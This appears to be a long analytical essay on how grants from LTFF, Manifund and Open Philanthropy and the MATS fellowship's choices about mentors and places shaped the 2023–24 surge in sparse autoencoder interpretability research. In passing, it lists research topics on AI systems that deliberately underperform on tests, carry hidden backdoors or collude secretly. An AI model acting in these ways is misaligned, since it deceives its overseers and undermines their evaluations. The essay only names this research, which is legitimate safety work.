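Hume explained his support in a comment on Manifund. He had been impressed by the people he met when he visited MATS, and he gave the example of Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research after the programme. Hume wrote that Hobbhahn's interpretability research at MATS had "helped inform the Anthropic interpretability team's strategy". He did not say what the research was about or mention sparse autoencoders, but his example of a MATS fellow influencing Anthropic complicates the idea that MATS simply passed on Anthropic's ideas.

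Hume also funded Apollo, where Lee Sharkey worked. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever*, Hume and two other regrantors gave Apollo $335,000 between August and December 2023. Manifund gives regrantors budgets to distribute as they see fit, so the money Hume directed to MATS may not have been his own.

So a co-author of Anthropic's SAE paper was helping to fund both the main fellowship programme and the organisation that employed one of its SAE mentors. This is some of the best evidence for the common-source explanation. But the sums were modest. Apollo had already raised $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another AI safety funder. Open Philanthropy's November 2023 grants to MATS were nearly eighteen times what the Manifund donors contributed to the winter round.

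### Grants to individuals before the surge

Several early grants funded other work by people who later became important to SAE research. The LTFF gave Arthur Conmy $52,000 for six months of mechanistic interpretability research with Neel Nanda, according to ARM Fund's *Grants*, a list of past awards by the same grantmakers. Conmy later helped Nanda mentor fellows in the winter 2023–24 round.

In July 2023, two regrantors gave $25,000 to Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher, and $2,500 to Neuronpedia, which was then a plan for a game. Neither grant was for SAEs. Bloom was then studying the decision transformer, a network that learns to choose actions, and in June 2023 the LTFF had paid for another researcher to join him. Bloom's SAELens software and the Neuronpedia website later became widely used SAE tools, and Manifund now presents the grants as early support for them. Manifund was raising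 money when it picked these examples, so they are not typical of its grants. They show that a small grant could keep a researcher in the field long enough to take up a method that neither the researcher nor the donor had in mind.

### The LTFF's grants for sparse coding

The LessWrong version of *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations*, by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, drew the dispute over the independent researchers' work. It includes a table of the amount, purpose and award date of each public grant. Three of the October 2023 grants went to people who co-wrote the Cunningham paper.

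| Researcher | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Logan Smith (Riggs) | $40,000 | To continue work on sparse autoencoders for finding features automatically |
| Hoagy Cunningham | $35,923 | To draft a paper on sparse coding by the end of the MATS phase, and for later research |
| Aidan Ewart | $7,929 | Six months of part-time research on language model interpretability |

Only the grants to Smith and Cunningham were earmarked. Together they came to $75,923, or 1.4% of the $5,363,105 that the LTFF paid out in the period. Thirteen other grants in the table, totaling $544,273, mention mechanistic interpretability but not SAEs. The LTFF funded a wide range of interpretability work, and SAEs were a small part of it.

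Smith's case shows that a grant's stated purpose can differ from the work it funds. The fund had supported Smith for two years at $40,000 every six months, or about $160,000. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier grant to Smith for building language model tools to help alignment researchers by giving feedback and generating content, but Zhang's account of what the grant achieved is about the SAE paper. Smith had changed subject while the fund kept paying, and the grant description did not reflect the change until October.

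The grant dates can be misleading too. Cunningham's award is dated October, the month after his team submitted the paper, but he probably applied during the summer or earlier. The fund generally took its grant descriptions from the applications, and his refers to finishing a draft by the end of the MATS phase, which closed on 1 September. Treating the award date as the start of the project would place the start about five months too late. The expectation of a grant may still have encouraged Cunningham to continue.

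The October grants had to meet a high standard, because the fund was short of money and its threshold for approving grants had peaked around September 2023. Its managers evidently thought well of Smith and Cunningham before general excitement about SAEs had much time to develop. This is modest evidence that philanthropic money helped the early project when other support was scarce.

Seven LTFF grants from March and April 2024, totalling $242,442, paid for winter fellows to extend or continue their MATS projects. Their subjects included debate between AI systems, models that deliberately underperform on tests, and the internal workings of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. None of the seven descriptions mentions SAEs. One grant gave Ewart $23,159 to work on latent adversarial training, a method of making language models safer. He had worked on SAEs before the fellowship and changed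 subject during it, so the programme was not simply turning newcomers into SAE researchers.

### The higher bar for interpretability

The LTFF also made it harder for mechanistic interpretability projects to win grants. Zhang and colleagues explained that the area had become "less neglected" outside the fund, in both funding and hiring. They attributed this largely to recent advances, some of them by the fund's own grantees. They also wanted to encourage other kinds of technical safety work. They called the change mild to moderate and remained broadly optimistic about interpretability.

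The fund probably announced the change between autumn 2023 and the middle of 2024. Zhang and colleagues list the announcement among the fund's publications since its previous payout report. The new report has a payout date of 1 April 2024, but it mentions Golden Gate Claude, which Anthropic released in May, so Zhang must have finished writing it in May or later. The autumn 2023 papers are probably among the advances the fund had in mind.

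The fund made interpretability grants harder to get while grants for most other subjects were becoming easier to get. As donations came in after September 2023, it lowered its overall bar to about where it had been early that year. A funder that wanted to drive the SAE surge would have made interpretability grants easier to get. The surge continued through 2024 anyway, which suggests that LTFF money was no longer essential to it.

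This does not show that the field could have done without philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's grants to MATS, along with jobs at AI companies, helped make interpretability less neglected. The two funders were not fully separate either. Open Philanthropy had matched donations to the LTFF at two to one, although the LTFF had been distancing itself from Open Philanthropy since August 2023. The LTFF's managers made a similar argument about AI safety as a whole when they closed the fund in 2026. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the LTFF's chair wrote that few others had made such grants when the fund began in 2017, but that several large programmes now did.

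### Nanda's grants in 2024

The clearest case of a mentor directing money towards SAEs came after the surge had begun. Nanda was another of Manifund's regrantors, with an initial budget of $250,000. According to Manifund's *Neel Nanda*, the profile that lists his grants, the first three were all for SAEs:

- $4,000 to train open-source autoencoders
- $55,000 for four to six months of independent research on improving them
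- $11,000 to study their features using sparse feature circuits, a way of tracing how features affect one another

He next gave $16,047 for computing costs so that four MATS fellows could scale up a "promising new method", which the title does not identify. He later gave $6,800 to support SAELens and related projects. He gave MATS itself only a token $50 because he thought it needed larger funders.

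The smallest SAE grant has the fullest explanation. Tom McGrath, a former DeepMind researcher, asked for $10,000 in *Train great open-source sparse autoencoders* and raised $4,025. He wanted to compare ways of training SAEs, publish the best settings and release trained autoencoders, starting with a set for MATS fellows to use on GPT-2 small, an older language model from OpenAI. Bloom was his collaborator.

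Nanda had encouraged McGrath to apply. Nanda argued that researchers were proposing many new training methods with "wildly varying amounts of rigour" and that few people were checking them or trying them together. But he paid less than half what McGrath wanted, because Google DeepMind also hoped to release autoencoders and the project might duplicate its work. He also declared a conflict of interest, because Bloom was one of his MATS fellows and his other fellows would benefit from the results.

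This grant supports the enlargement explanation. Nanda could supervise fellows, fund tools for them and advise a donor platform on which projects to fund, all on the same subject. In his comments on McGrath's project, Nanda mentions training advice that Anthropic published in April 2024, so he made the grant at least six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* and after the winter fellows had finished the main programme. The money could enlarge or prolong the surge, but it came too late to start it. McGrath had worked on interpretability at DeepMind before he applied and was already paying for the project himself, so he might have trained autoencoders without the grant.

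### General support and the limits of the records

The LTFF's two earmarked grants and the four of Nanda's that name SAEs or SAELens total $152,723. Open Philanthropy's awards to MATS from November 2023 to June 2024 total about $9.1 million, roughly sixty times as much. Only part of that paid for SAE research. In its Manifund appeal, MATS put the cost of one fellow at about $35,000, excluding staff time. At that price, five fellows working on SAEs would have cost $175,000, more than the six grants combined.

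Most of the philanthropic money behind fellows' SAE research was therefore probably general support. It let mentors take on more people, and the mentors' interests strongly influenced what those people studied. If Nanda and Sharkey had preferred another method in early 2024, the same grants would have funded that instead. This is a reason to give the mentors more credit than the donors for the choice of SAEs, although the donors had some influence through their opinion of the mentors.

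The earmarked total is also a minimum. Zhang and colleagues report that 13 LTFF grantees, who received $529,819 in total, asked the fund not to publish anything about their grants. That is about seven times what the fund openly gave for sparse coding. Another 25 grantees, who received $790,251, asked to be anonymous. One anonymous grant paid for research on identifying features from their information content, and another for part-time research under Nanda that extended a MATS project. Either could have involved SAEs. David Udell's $80,000 was for "technical AI alignment research", a description too broad to show whether the grant funded SAE work.

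To find out what the grants changed, a researcher would have to know what rejected applicants did next. If most of them had studied SAEs anyway, the grants would matter less. The LTFF accepted 159 of the 672 applications it considered in detail. Comparing interpretability applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected would be especially useful, because the two groups should be similar. But the fund published only hypothetical examples of narrow rejections, and some rejected applicants may have found another funder.

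## MATS records on mentors, places and projects

Donors gave MATS general support, so MATS decided whom to train and in what kinds of research. The number of people who worked on sparse autoencoders in winter 2023–24 resulted from a series of decisions about people, beginning with the executive team's choice of mentors. Nobody at MATS had to set that number.

### Choosing mentors and giving out places

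Prospective mentors sent in an expression of interest. The executive team considered how much each person's research would reduce catastrophic risk from AI, what trusted experts thought of it, and whether it might open a new direction for the field. The team also weighed each person's experience, what they would do without MATS, and how choosing them would affect the wider supply of ideas and researchers.

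MATS explained the last of these concerns in its review of the round. It wrote that if it supported too many mentors with one style of research, "we might unintentionally steer the composition of the AI safety research ...". It had about 60 fellows, or 12% of the roughly 500 technical researchers it estimated were in the field. The creation and enlargement explanations both require MATS to have been large enough to influence the field in this way, and MATS thought it was. Its criteria for the previous summer had already included much the same question.

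MATS named 23 mentors for the winter round, although its summary gives the number as 20. Seven were returning, including Nanda and Sharkey. Most mentors wanted more fellows than MATS could afford, so the executive team allocated places by estimating the value of one more fellow under each mentor. It might give an experienced mentor a fourth fellow before giving a new mentor a first, but a new mentor's first fellow might be worth more than an experienced mentor's eighth.

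Nanda had ten of the round's 63 fellows. An even split among the 23 mentors would have given each fewer than three, so MATS must have rated his supervision very highly. His taste in problems therefore affected about 16% of the fellows.

MATS and AI Safety Support cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour after former fellows said they would have come for less, and the saving paid for about 18 more places. Decisions about pay could therefore add people to a research direction without anyone having considered that direction.

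### How mentors chose fellows and projects

MATS admitted 15% of the round's 429 applicants. Acceptance rates for individual mentors ranged from 2.6% to 33%, and most mentors set their own demanding tasks. Nanda asked applicants to spend about ten hours, and at most 16, on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability and then show him their progress.

Anyone who completed this task already had some interest in interpretability and some ability to work on it, so Nanda's stream did not turn uninterested people into interpretability researchers. But the task did not require an interest in sparse autoencoders, and a good applicant could have chosen a different problem.

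Mentors then usually shaped the projects. MATS reported that in the summer 2023 round, about a quarter of fellows had total control over their research direction, another quarter took an assigned project or picked one from a list, and the remaining half were somewhere in between. *MATS mentor selection* (Filan and Kidd, 2025) describes a "chain of trust" in which advisers select mentors, mentors select fellows, and fellows often select the projects.

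These descriptions are compatible, because a fellow can make the final choice from a range of projects that interest the mentor. Nanda later told applicants that SAE projects had been his main interest in previous rounds. A fellow who wanted his attention and his endorsement for the extension phase had good reason to choose an SAE project, even if Nanda never assigned one.

### Nanda's training phase

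According to *Apply for MATS Winter 2023-24*, Nanda's applicants had an earlier deadline than the others because he trained them before making his final selection. The training ran online from 20 November to 22 December 2023, starting less than seven weeks after Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*.

Thirty trainees competed for places. Another 14 people audited the course, knowing they could not go on to the research phase. For the first three weeks, Nanda did research live in front of the group, led sessions on open problems and lectured on SAEs and the field's core techniques. The trainees programmed in pairs and debated whether mechanistic interpretability was useful at all. Their reading groups covered *Toy Models of Superposition*, *Towards Monosemanticity* and two papers about tracing computations through a transformer.

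MATS fellows could also use a set of coding exercises on toy models of superposition and sparse autoencoders, with tests to check their solutions. The exercises' author expected most readers to be interested only in the sparse autoencoder part.

The trainees spent the last two weeks on a research sprint in pairs. Nanda admitted ten of the 30, based mainly on their sprint results. The successful pairs continued their sprint projects in Berkeley, so they had chosen their subjects by mid-December, about ten weeks after Anthropic's paper and several weeks before the research phase began. This is one of the few dates available for when researchers chose their topics.

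The date is consistent with the idea spreading through Anthropic's paper, but the trainees read the paper under unusual conditions. A well-known researcher had selected it, was lecturing on the method, and would soon judge their work. Someone who read it at home might have found it just as interesting but would have had less reason to start a project on it that month.

Nanda had trained applicants this way in at least two earlier rounds, so he added SAEs to an existing course rather than creating one to promote them. Demand for the course also exceeded the available funding. MATS reported that 24 trainees received a $4,800 stipend and 15 others took part without one.

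Twenty trainees and 14 auditors received the teaching but no research place. If any of them later published on SAEs, their affiliations might not mention MATS, and they would be missed in a count of MATS authors. The training could therefore have enlarged the surge more than the list of fellows shows. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* gives some evidence that the training taught lasting skills. Fellows named Nanda's training, along with existing software and tutorials, as a way they had learned to do interpretability research.

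### Three percentages for one round

MATS gave three figures for how much of the winter round was about interpretability.

| Share | Unit | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | Talks at the closing symposium | Interpretability of any kind |
| 37% | Talks at the closing symposium | Mechanistic interpretability |
| 44% | Fellows' research | Interpretability |

The 52% and 37% figures differ because MATS counted some research on the inside of a network as interpretability but not as mechanistic interpretability. This research does not try to explain what the network's parts compute.

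The difference between 52% and 44% probably arises because one figure counts talks and the other counts people. Suppose two fellows study interpretability separately while two others share a project on testing models for dangerous abilities. Half of the fellows work on interpretability, but if each project gets one talk, two of the three talks are about interpretability. A talk could also cover a project that used an interpretability method but was mainly about something else.

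MATS reported that about a fifth of final projects in the summer 2023 round involved mechanistic interpretability, which would be about 12 of the 60 fellows. If the share of talks roughly matches the share of people, that number roughly doubled in the winter round, to about 23 of 63.

The dates make it doubtful that the papers of autumn 2023 caused the increase. MATS had a list of mentors ready when it opened applications on 20 October, 16 days after Anthropic's paper came out. It had probably chosen most of them before anyone outside Anthropic's circle of early readers had seen the paper. Interpretability was already growing within MATS for other reasons. The paper's release better explains why interpretability fellows turned to SAEs than why there were so many of these fellows.

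### How many fellows worked on SAEs

None of the three percentages shows how many projects were about SAEs. Lists of papers give a better idea, although they omit work that fellows published only as blog posts or software. MATS's *Winter 2024* page, which covers the winter 2023–24 round, lists 19 papers and names the fellows behind each. Three are about sparse autoencoders or transcoders, a closely related kind of network that approximates what a layer does instead of reconstructing its activations. The percentages below come from counting the entries on this page and a similar MATS page for summer 2024.

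| | Winter 2023–24 | Summer 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows in the round | 63 | About 90 |
| Papers listed | 19 | 35 |
| Papers mainly about or using SAEs or transcoders | 3 (16%) | 11 (31%) |
| Fellows named on those papers | 6 (10% of the round) | 16 (about 18%) |

At least six winter fellows worked on SAEs. The page names only 32 fellows, about half the round. If the other half were equally likely to work on SAEs, the total would be about 12, still fewer than half of the fellows doing interpretability research. Other interpretability fellows wrote mathematical proofs about small transformers, confined a network's abilities to chosen parts of it, or studied Mamba. The 44% figure is therefore a poor proxy for the number of people working on SAEs.

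Two of the 19 papers on the winter page may belong to the summer 2023 round. Victoria Krakovna co-authored both, and she mentored that summer but is not among the 23 mentors named for the winter. The page also can't be used to date the research, because 12 of the entries are dated 17 August 2026, long after the research came out.

Nanda co-wrote two of the three winter papers, with five of the six fellows, and Sharkey co-wrote the third. If all five fellows were in Nanda's stream, they made up half of it. SAE research in the winter round was concentrated under two mentors who were already committed to the method.

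The summer papers come from a wider group. Nanda co-wrote five of the 11, Arthur Conmy two others and Sharkey one more. None of these mentors is an author of the remaining three. One of those three was by Anish Mudide, and MATS's *Anish Mudide* lists Christian Schroeder de Witt of the University of Oxford as his mentor. Schroeder de Witt's other papers on the two pages are about hidden backdoors in language models and secret collusion between AI systems. Mudide was an undergraduate at MIT, where he was advised by Max Tegmark, who also co-wrote the paper. The topic may well have come from Mudide or from MIT, with MATS providing the time and another supervisor.

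Adam Karvonen is a more typical case. MATS's profile of him, *Adam Karvonen*, records that he worked on ways to evaluate SAEs in Nanda's summer stream. He had already done independent interpretability research, including a study of a language model that plays chess, so MATS did not introduce him to the field. The profile does not show whether he would have concentrated on evaluating SAEs without Nanda.

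Fellows also spread interest among themselves. Alongside MATS's official seminars, they organised a winter workshop around the Neuronpedia website, and some invited Logan Riggs, from Cunningham's team, to give a talk. These events suggest that mentors were not the only source of enthusiasm, though by then the fellows had been living and working together for some time.

### The fellows as a share of the field

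The warning about 60 fellows in a field of 500 concerned AI safety research as a whole. Mechanistic interpretability was a much smaller field. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2024) estimated that it had perhaps 50 full-time positions, 17 of them on Anthropic's team. By the 44% figure, about 28 MATS fellows had just done interpretability research, which is more than half the estimated number of jobs.

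The comparison exaggerates the amount of work they did, because the main research phase lasted only ten weeks:

28 fellows × 10/52 of a year ≈ 5.4 person-years

Fifty full-time researchers supply 50 person-years a year, so the fellows' main phase added about 11%. This is slightly too high because Anthropic was counting only mechanistic interpretability. The corresponding figure for the fellows is 37%, which gives about 23 fellows and 4.5 person-years.

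The extension phase pushes the estimate the other way. Thirty-six fellows continued for about four months. If interpretability had the same 44% share among them, the extra work was

16 fellows × 4/12 of a year ≈ 5.3 person-years

The two phases together come to almost 11 person-years, about a fifth of the work that everyone in a full-time post does in a year. That is a substantial addition from one round of one programme, but the field would still have done most of its research without it.

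For SAEs alone, the numbers are smaller and less certain. Six fellows who stayed for both phases would have supplied about 3.2 person-years of work, and 12 would have supplied 6.3. Anthropic's 17 people supplied about nine over the same length of time, but only some of that went into SAEs, since dictionary learning was one of the team's three main groups. So the MATS fellows may have spent about as much time on SAEs as Anthropic did. An hour of a fellow's time was not equivalent to an hour of an Anthropic researcher's, though, because many fellows were still learning how to do research and Anthropic had far more computing power.

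Headcount is the better measure of how many newcomers a programme introduces to a subject. Anthropic's interpretability team hired ten people in 2023. MATS had more than twice as many people doing interpretability research in a single winter, and Nanda's course taught 34 others. MATS thus brought many more people into the field than its share of the research suggests. This is more consistent with MATS enlarging the surge than creating it, because a programme can introduce many people to an idea that someone else supplied.

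### The planned cut

After the winter round, MATS decided that mechanistic interpretability had been "relatively over-represented" and that it would shift places to other subjects. Ryan Kidd gave the targets in the LessWrong discussion of its review:

| Subject | Winter 2023–24 | Target for summer 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 44% | 35% |
| Evaluations and demonstrations of dangerous abilities | 18% | 17% |
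| Oversight and control of AI systems | 17% | 27% |

If MATS met its 35 per cent target exactly, 31 or 32 of its roughly 90 fellows worked on interpretability, compared with about 28 in the winter. Interpretability's share would then have fallen, but its number of fellows would have risen slightly because the programme was growing.

A reader tried to check the plan by counting mentors and found 11 of 39 (28%) working on mechanistic interpretability, compared with about eight of 23 (35%) in the winter. Another participant in the discussion, who had supervised ten fellows that winter and was evidently Nanda, objected that the number of fellows is a much better measure. A round could have fewer interpretability mentors but just as many interpretability fellows if the remaining mentors had large streams.

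Meanwhile SAEs became more prominent on MATS's lists of papers, with the number of named fellows rising from six to 16. Some of the increase may reflect which papers MATS chose to list, or how quickly researchers can turn an SAE project into a paper, but it is large even allowing for this.

This probably happened because MATS was adjusting interpretability as a whole, while mentors and fellows chose the topics within it. By summer 2024 SAEs had better software and more open questions than they had the previous December, and they had worked on a large commercial model, so an interpretability fellow had more reason to study them. The growth in SAE work counts against the idea that MATS's leaders promoted SAEs, because they were trying to reduce interpretability's share of the programme at the time.

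MATS chose mentors more formally for winter 2024–25. Filan and Kidd report that 87 prospective mentors asked for 223 fellows, when MATS expected to take 80. Twelve outside advisers rated the prospective mentors, usually in the advisers' own areas of expertise. MATS generally accepted anyone who averaged seven out of ten or more, and chose among those between five and seven to increase the variety of research. Mentor applicants in interpretability were less successful than those in other subjects, but those accepted had relatively many fellows, so interpretability had a larger share of fellows than of mentors.

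The advisers included staff from AI companies' safety teams and from organisations that make AI safety grants. The common-source explanation predicts that people who fund or hire researchers will also help choose who trains them. However, this group reduced interpretability's share of mentors, and it began work after most of the surge had taken place. MATS at first kept the advisers' names private to encourage honest ratings. One reader replied that statistics about anonymous advisers gave outsiders little to audit, and MATS later published some of the names.

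### Did MATS choose its fellows' interests?

Akash, the LessWrong commenter who thought MATS influences what its fellows care about, wanted more of them to study governance. He acknowledged that his work in AI policy might bias him. He pointed to the ERA fellowship, which had decided to give two-thirds of its places to governance and technical governance, as an example of a choice MATS could have made.

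Kidd replied that MATS had tried to recruit governance and strategy mentors. In summer 2023 it approached seven researchers in those fields, and only one was interested. It had little success the following winter either. For the next two rounds it contacted 25 people and received seven more expressions of interest. Kidd thought that other fellowships already had many of the available mentors, and that some governance researchers might not want to associate with a programme so closely tied to AI alignment. He also reported that interpretability attracted the most interest among 1,331 applicants and 54 potential mentors for the coming rounds.

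The shortage of governance mentors convincingly explains why MATS had so little governance research, but not why interpretability had such a large share of the technical places. MATS could have moved those places to oversight or control, as it soon planned to do. The applicants' preferences also depended partly on MATS's earlier choice of mentors. People applied knowing who had mentored there before, and someone who wanted to work with Nanda was more likely to apply than someone who wanted a mentor MATS had never had.

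Akash was worried that so many fellows wanted jobs at the leading AI companies. Nanda acknowledged his bias as a DeepMind employee, but replied that 44% of fellows had done interpretability research and that those companies had some of the best teams for it, so the fellows' plans were reasonable if they wanted to stay in the field. This is a good defence of the fellows, but it doesn't explain why 44% of them had worked on interpretability, which is what Akash was asking.

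Another critic, in a later discussion of MATS, described how a training programme might amplify whatever is already popular. Quick, easily judged results make a subject look productive, which attracts money and people and leads to more results. He imagined a field with 10,000 researchers in mechanistic interpretability and ten in agent foundations, the theoretical study of how rational agents reason and act. Most jobs and concrete project ideas would be in interpretability, so a programme that trained people to meet demand would send nearly everyone there, whether or not it was the better subject.

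His description fits SAEs unusually well, although he was not writing about them. They took little compute to train and had many open problems. A ten-week programme that ends with a symposium favours this kind of research. If this account is right, MATS could have enlarged the surge without anyone there intending it.

Akash's objection is weaker for mechanistic interpretability as a whole than for sparse autoencoders. Nanda's entry task shows that his fellows already cared about interpretability when they applied. The lectures, the reading groups and a mentor who preferred SAE projects later pushed them towards one method. MATS's executive team influenced the choice of method mainly by giving that mentor ten places.

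### Other fellowships

Newcomers learned about sparse autoencoders at ARENA as well as at MATS. ARENA, a London course in machine learning engineering for AI safety, added the method to its interpretability teaching. Its students worked through prepared exercises, so the course mainly gave them the skills to start a project elsewhere.

LASR Labs, also in London, puts participants into small teams that each write a research paper. In summer 2024 one of its teams studied SAEs under Joseph Bloom, who had been a fellow in Nanda's winter stream months earlier. A count of MATS fellows would not include his team, even though MATS had helped to train its supervisor.

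SPAR, a remote and mostly part-time programme, pairs mentors with people who want experience of AI safety research. It pays no stipends, so it can expand cheaply. In one later round it accepted about 300 people, roughly three times as many as MATS. Because SPAR's projects cover all of AI safety, its size cannot be used to estimate how many participants worked on SAEs.

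## Surveys and first-hand accounts of the alternatives

At the start of the winter 2023–24 round, MATS asked its fellows to complete the sentence "If MATS didn't exist, this winter I would most likely be…". Fellows could give more than one answer.

| Alternative | Share of fellows | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Independent alignment research without a mentor | 24% | 15 |
| A job at a technology company outside alignment | 21% | 13 |
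| Independent alignment research with a mentor | 13% | 8 |
| Classes | 13% | 8 |

MATS gave a headcount only for mentored research. The other three numbers apply the percentages to all 63 fellows.

Between 15 and 23 fellows (24% to 37%) expected to do alignment research that winter even without MATS, depending on how many people chose both kinds of research. Seven of the eight who expected to have a mentor were students, who could often turn to an academic supervisor. Up to 21 fellows expected to be in a technology job or in classes, and for them MATS added a winter of research. It may only have brought their start forward, because the question covered a single winter and someone with a software job in January could have moved into the field by summer.

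MATS did not ask the fellows what they would have studied without the program. A fellow who had left a software job would not have written an SAE paper that winter without MATS, but one who would otherwise have done research alone might have trained SAEs anyway. The survey cannot show whether MATS changed that second fellow's topic. MATS also published the results for the round as a whole, so the ten fellows in Nanda's stream could have answered quite differently from the other 53.

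In a survey of former fellows, about 35% said they would have taken part without a stipend. The average minimum among the rest was $3,486 a month, well below the $4,800 that winter fellows received. Some had savings or a job to go back to. MATS noted that the survey missed anyone who had stayed away because the stipend was too low, and that former fellows already knew how valuable the programme was to them. Even so, the answers suggest that many people mainly needed a place with a mentor and would have come for a smaller stipend.

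Fellows told MATS what they would otherwise have done that winter just after it had accepted them, so their answers are likely biased, though the bias could run either way. A fellow could make MATS look more important by claiming to have had an ordinary job lined up, or seem more committed by claiming to have had research plans. The end-of-round rating of 9.2 out of 10 for likelihood of recommending MATS is even less useful, because people can enjoy a programme that changed very little about their work.

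### What the mentors gave up

Mentoring took time from the mentors' own research. In MATS's survey, 74% of the mentors who responded said it competed with their projects outside the programme. The other 26% said they would have spent some of the time on projects they had no time for during MATS. Almost all respondents (95%) said that taking one more fellow would slow their own work.

Some of the fellows' output therefore replaced research that the mentors would have done themselves. If Nanda or Sharkey would have spent those hours on SAEs, counting every fellow's paper as an addition overstates what MATS contributed. But the exchange was a favourable one. By the fellows' estimates, the median mentor spent two hours a week communicating with each fellow, and the average was three. A fellow worked about 40 hours a week, so an hour of the mentor's time would have to be worth between 13 and 20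 of the fellow's hours to cancel the gain:

40 ÷ 3 ≈ 13 and 40 ÷ 2 = 20

The estimate leaves out the time mentors spent choosing applicants and reading drafts, so the real threshold was lower. Some mentors also said they would otherwise have mentored for another programme, where other newcomers would have received the same help.

MATS asked mentors to name the biggest thing that had happened because they took part, and published a few answers anonymously. One mentor wrote that a project on benchmarking interpretability was getting done and "otherwise wouldn't have". The mentor was probably Garriga-Alonso. According to MATS's *AI Interpretability* page, where mentors describe their streams, his fellows built one benchmark for interpretability methods in general and another to test whether SAEs recover the features a model actually uses.

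A second mentor credited an earlier round with creating the whole line of work on steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. No mentor made a similar claim about SAEs in the published answers. Because there are so few answers, this is only weak evidence that the mentors saw SAEs as an idea from elsewhere.

Other mentors claimed less. One thought two promising people had got a chance to try research, but added that they might not have been the mentor's own fellows, at least one of whom had another offer. Another expected to reach a given number of students three to six months sooner. Far fewer mentors said that MATS had advanced their own research agenda than had hoped it would. MATS attributed this mainly to first-time mentors expecting too much from ten weeks.

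### Did applicants already want interpretability?

Interpretability was the most popular subject among the 1,331 MATS applicants and 54 potential mentors in a chart Ryan Kidd published in 2024. MATS had not yet selected any of them for the coming rounds, so its choice of fellows cannot explain their interest.

MATS's choice of earlier mentors could still have shaped who applied and what they said. In *Apply for MATS Winter 2023-24*, MATS told candidates to read each stream's description before applying to work under a particular mentor, so someone with broad interests had good reason to emphasise whatever the mentors studied. The chart also came after the winter round and Anthropic's paper. To separate existing demand from the effect of the programme's reputation, MATS would need similar figures from people who had never considered applying, or from before it had interpretability mentors.

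Job prospects were an attraction as well as reputation. In April 2024, Anthropic invited readers of its research updates to apply for interpretability jobs and said it expected the team to grow substantially into 2025. A newcomer could reasonably have wanted to learn interpretability because a leading company was hiring for it, even if MATS had not existed.

Nanda was also attracting people to the subject outside MATS. In a 2023 interview, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, he described recording a three-hour commentary on an Anthropic paper, which he guessed had about 5,000 views. He estimated that the field had 30 to 50 people and joked that there was not much time left to join early. A student who discovered interpretability through such videos and then applied to Nanda's stream would appear in MATS's data as someone with a prior interest. That interest would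 be genuine, but it would have come from the same person who later chose among the applicants.

His training course had a similar effect on some applicants he turned down. Jay Bailey took it in winter 2022–23 and did not get a research place, but said it helped him decide whether to pursue interpretability long term. He later worked with Joseph Bloom on decision transformers. Itamar Pres, a trainee in summer 2023, said he finished it eager to do more and followed the field closely afterwards. MATS chose these testimonials, so they are not typical of everyone who missed out. They also come from rounds before the surge, and are evidence that the course strengthened interest in interpretability as a whole.

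None of this is evidence of a prior demand for SAEs, because Kidd's chart grouped all interpretability research together.

### Nanda's reasons for backing the method

The 2023 interview also records Nanda's interests before the surge. He placed superposition at the frontier of the field but was not yet promoting sparse autoencoders as a solution to it. The published outline has eight headings under superposition, and none mentions sparse autoencoders.

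Anthropic's paper changed that within weeks. In October 2023, Nanda replicated the work and was excited by his own results. He set aside the latents that almost never activated. Of the rest, six of the first eight he examined seemed interpretable, and about 92% were spread across many neurons, so a researcher looking at neurons individually or in small groups would probably have missed them. He had previously found such features hard to reason about, and now he had a way to find them. He wanted to see how well the method would work on larger models.

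Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had meanwhile tried other methods to work out how a language model stores facts in superposition, and had failed. He did not say that this failure led him to SAEs, but it would have made a new tool for the same problem more attractive.

By the following spring, SAEs were his main job as well as his main interest as a mentor. In *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, published on 19 April 2024, he and his colleagues gave their two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic research on them. He explained the appeal of SAEs in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk he gave while his team was focused on them. He said a key aim of the field was to break models down into units that mean something independently and can be studied in isolation.

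In July 2024 Nanda published *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*, a reading guide for newcomers. He called SAEs one of the "most promising tools in mech interp right now" and wrote that much of the field's frontier was there. But he also wrote that researchers' understanding of SAEs was still very limited, that nobody had a settled way to measure their quality, and that they ought to beat simpler methods on at least some real tasks if they were as useful as people thought. He warned readers not to conclude from Golden Gate Claude that they needed an SAE to steer a model.

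These weaknesses were part of the attraction for a mentor, since each was a possible project. In the guide, Nanda credits three SAE or transcoder papers to his MATS fellows, one of which proposed ways to measure quality. He also wrote that manual studies of how small models perform narrow tasks had been very popular in 2023 but had since gone somewhat out of fashion. Fellows who joined him a year earlier would probably have done more such work. This suggests that Anthropic's paper changed what he offered newcomers, and that his stream then amplified the paper's effect.

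In these statements he explains why he valued SAEs, but not explicitly why he steered fellows towards them. He came closest in his stream description for MATS, where he told applicants that they could soon do original research, "especially with me to tell you what to prioritise". He also said that he looked for people excited by the research questions that excited him, though he advised them not to tailor their applications to this.

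In February 2025, in *MATS Applications + Research Directions I'm Currently Excited About*, Nanda described his earlier preference for SAE projects much as he had in April and July 2024. The timing of his doubts is less clear. MATS's later profile of him dates his growing pessimism about ambitious interpretability to mid-2024, yet his reading guide was still enthusiastic about SAEs that July. He may have lost faith in fully understanding models before he lost interest in SAEs. In 2025 he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that the ambitious vision had not worked out very well but that it had been right to test it. People seldom describe their old bets as foolish, so his statements from 2023 and 2024 are a better guide to why he made this one.

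### How fellows came to the topic

Bloom wrote the fullest account by a fellow, a progress update from around January 2024 for the donors who had funded his work on decision transformers through Manifund. The work had gone more slowly than he expected. His two recent posts had not been popular, and some researchers told him that it might be time to change direction. He had also bet that interpretability would be harder in language models than it turned out to be.

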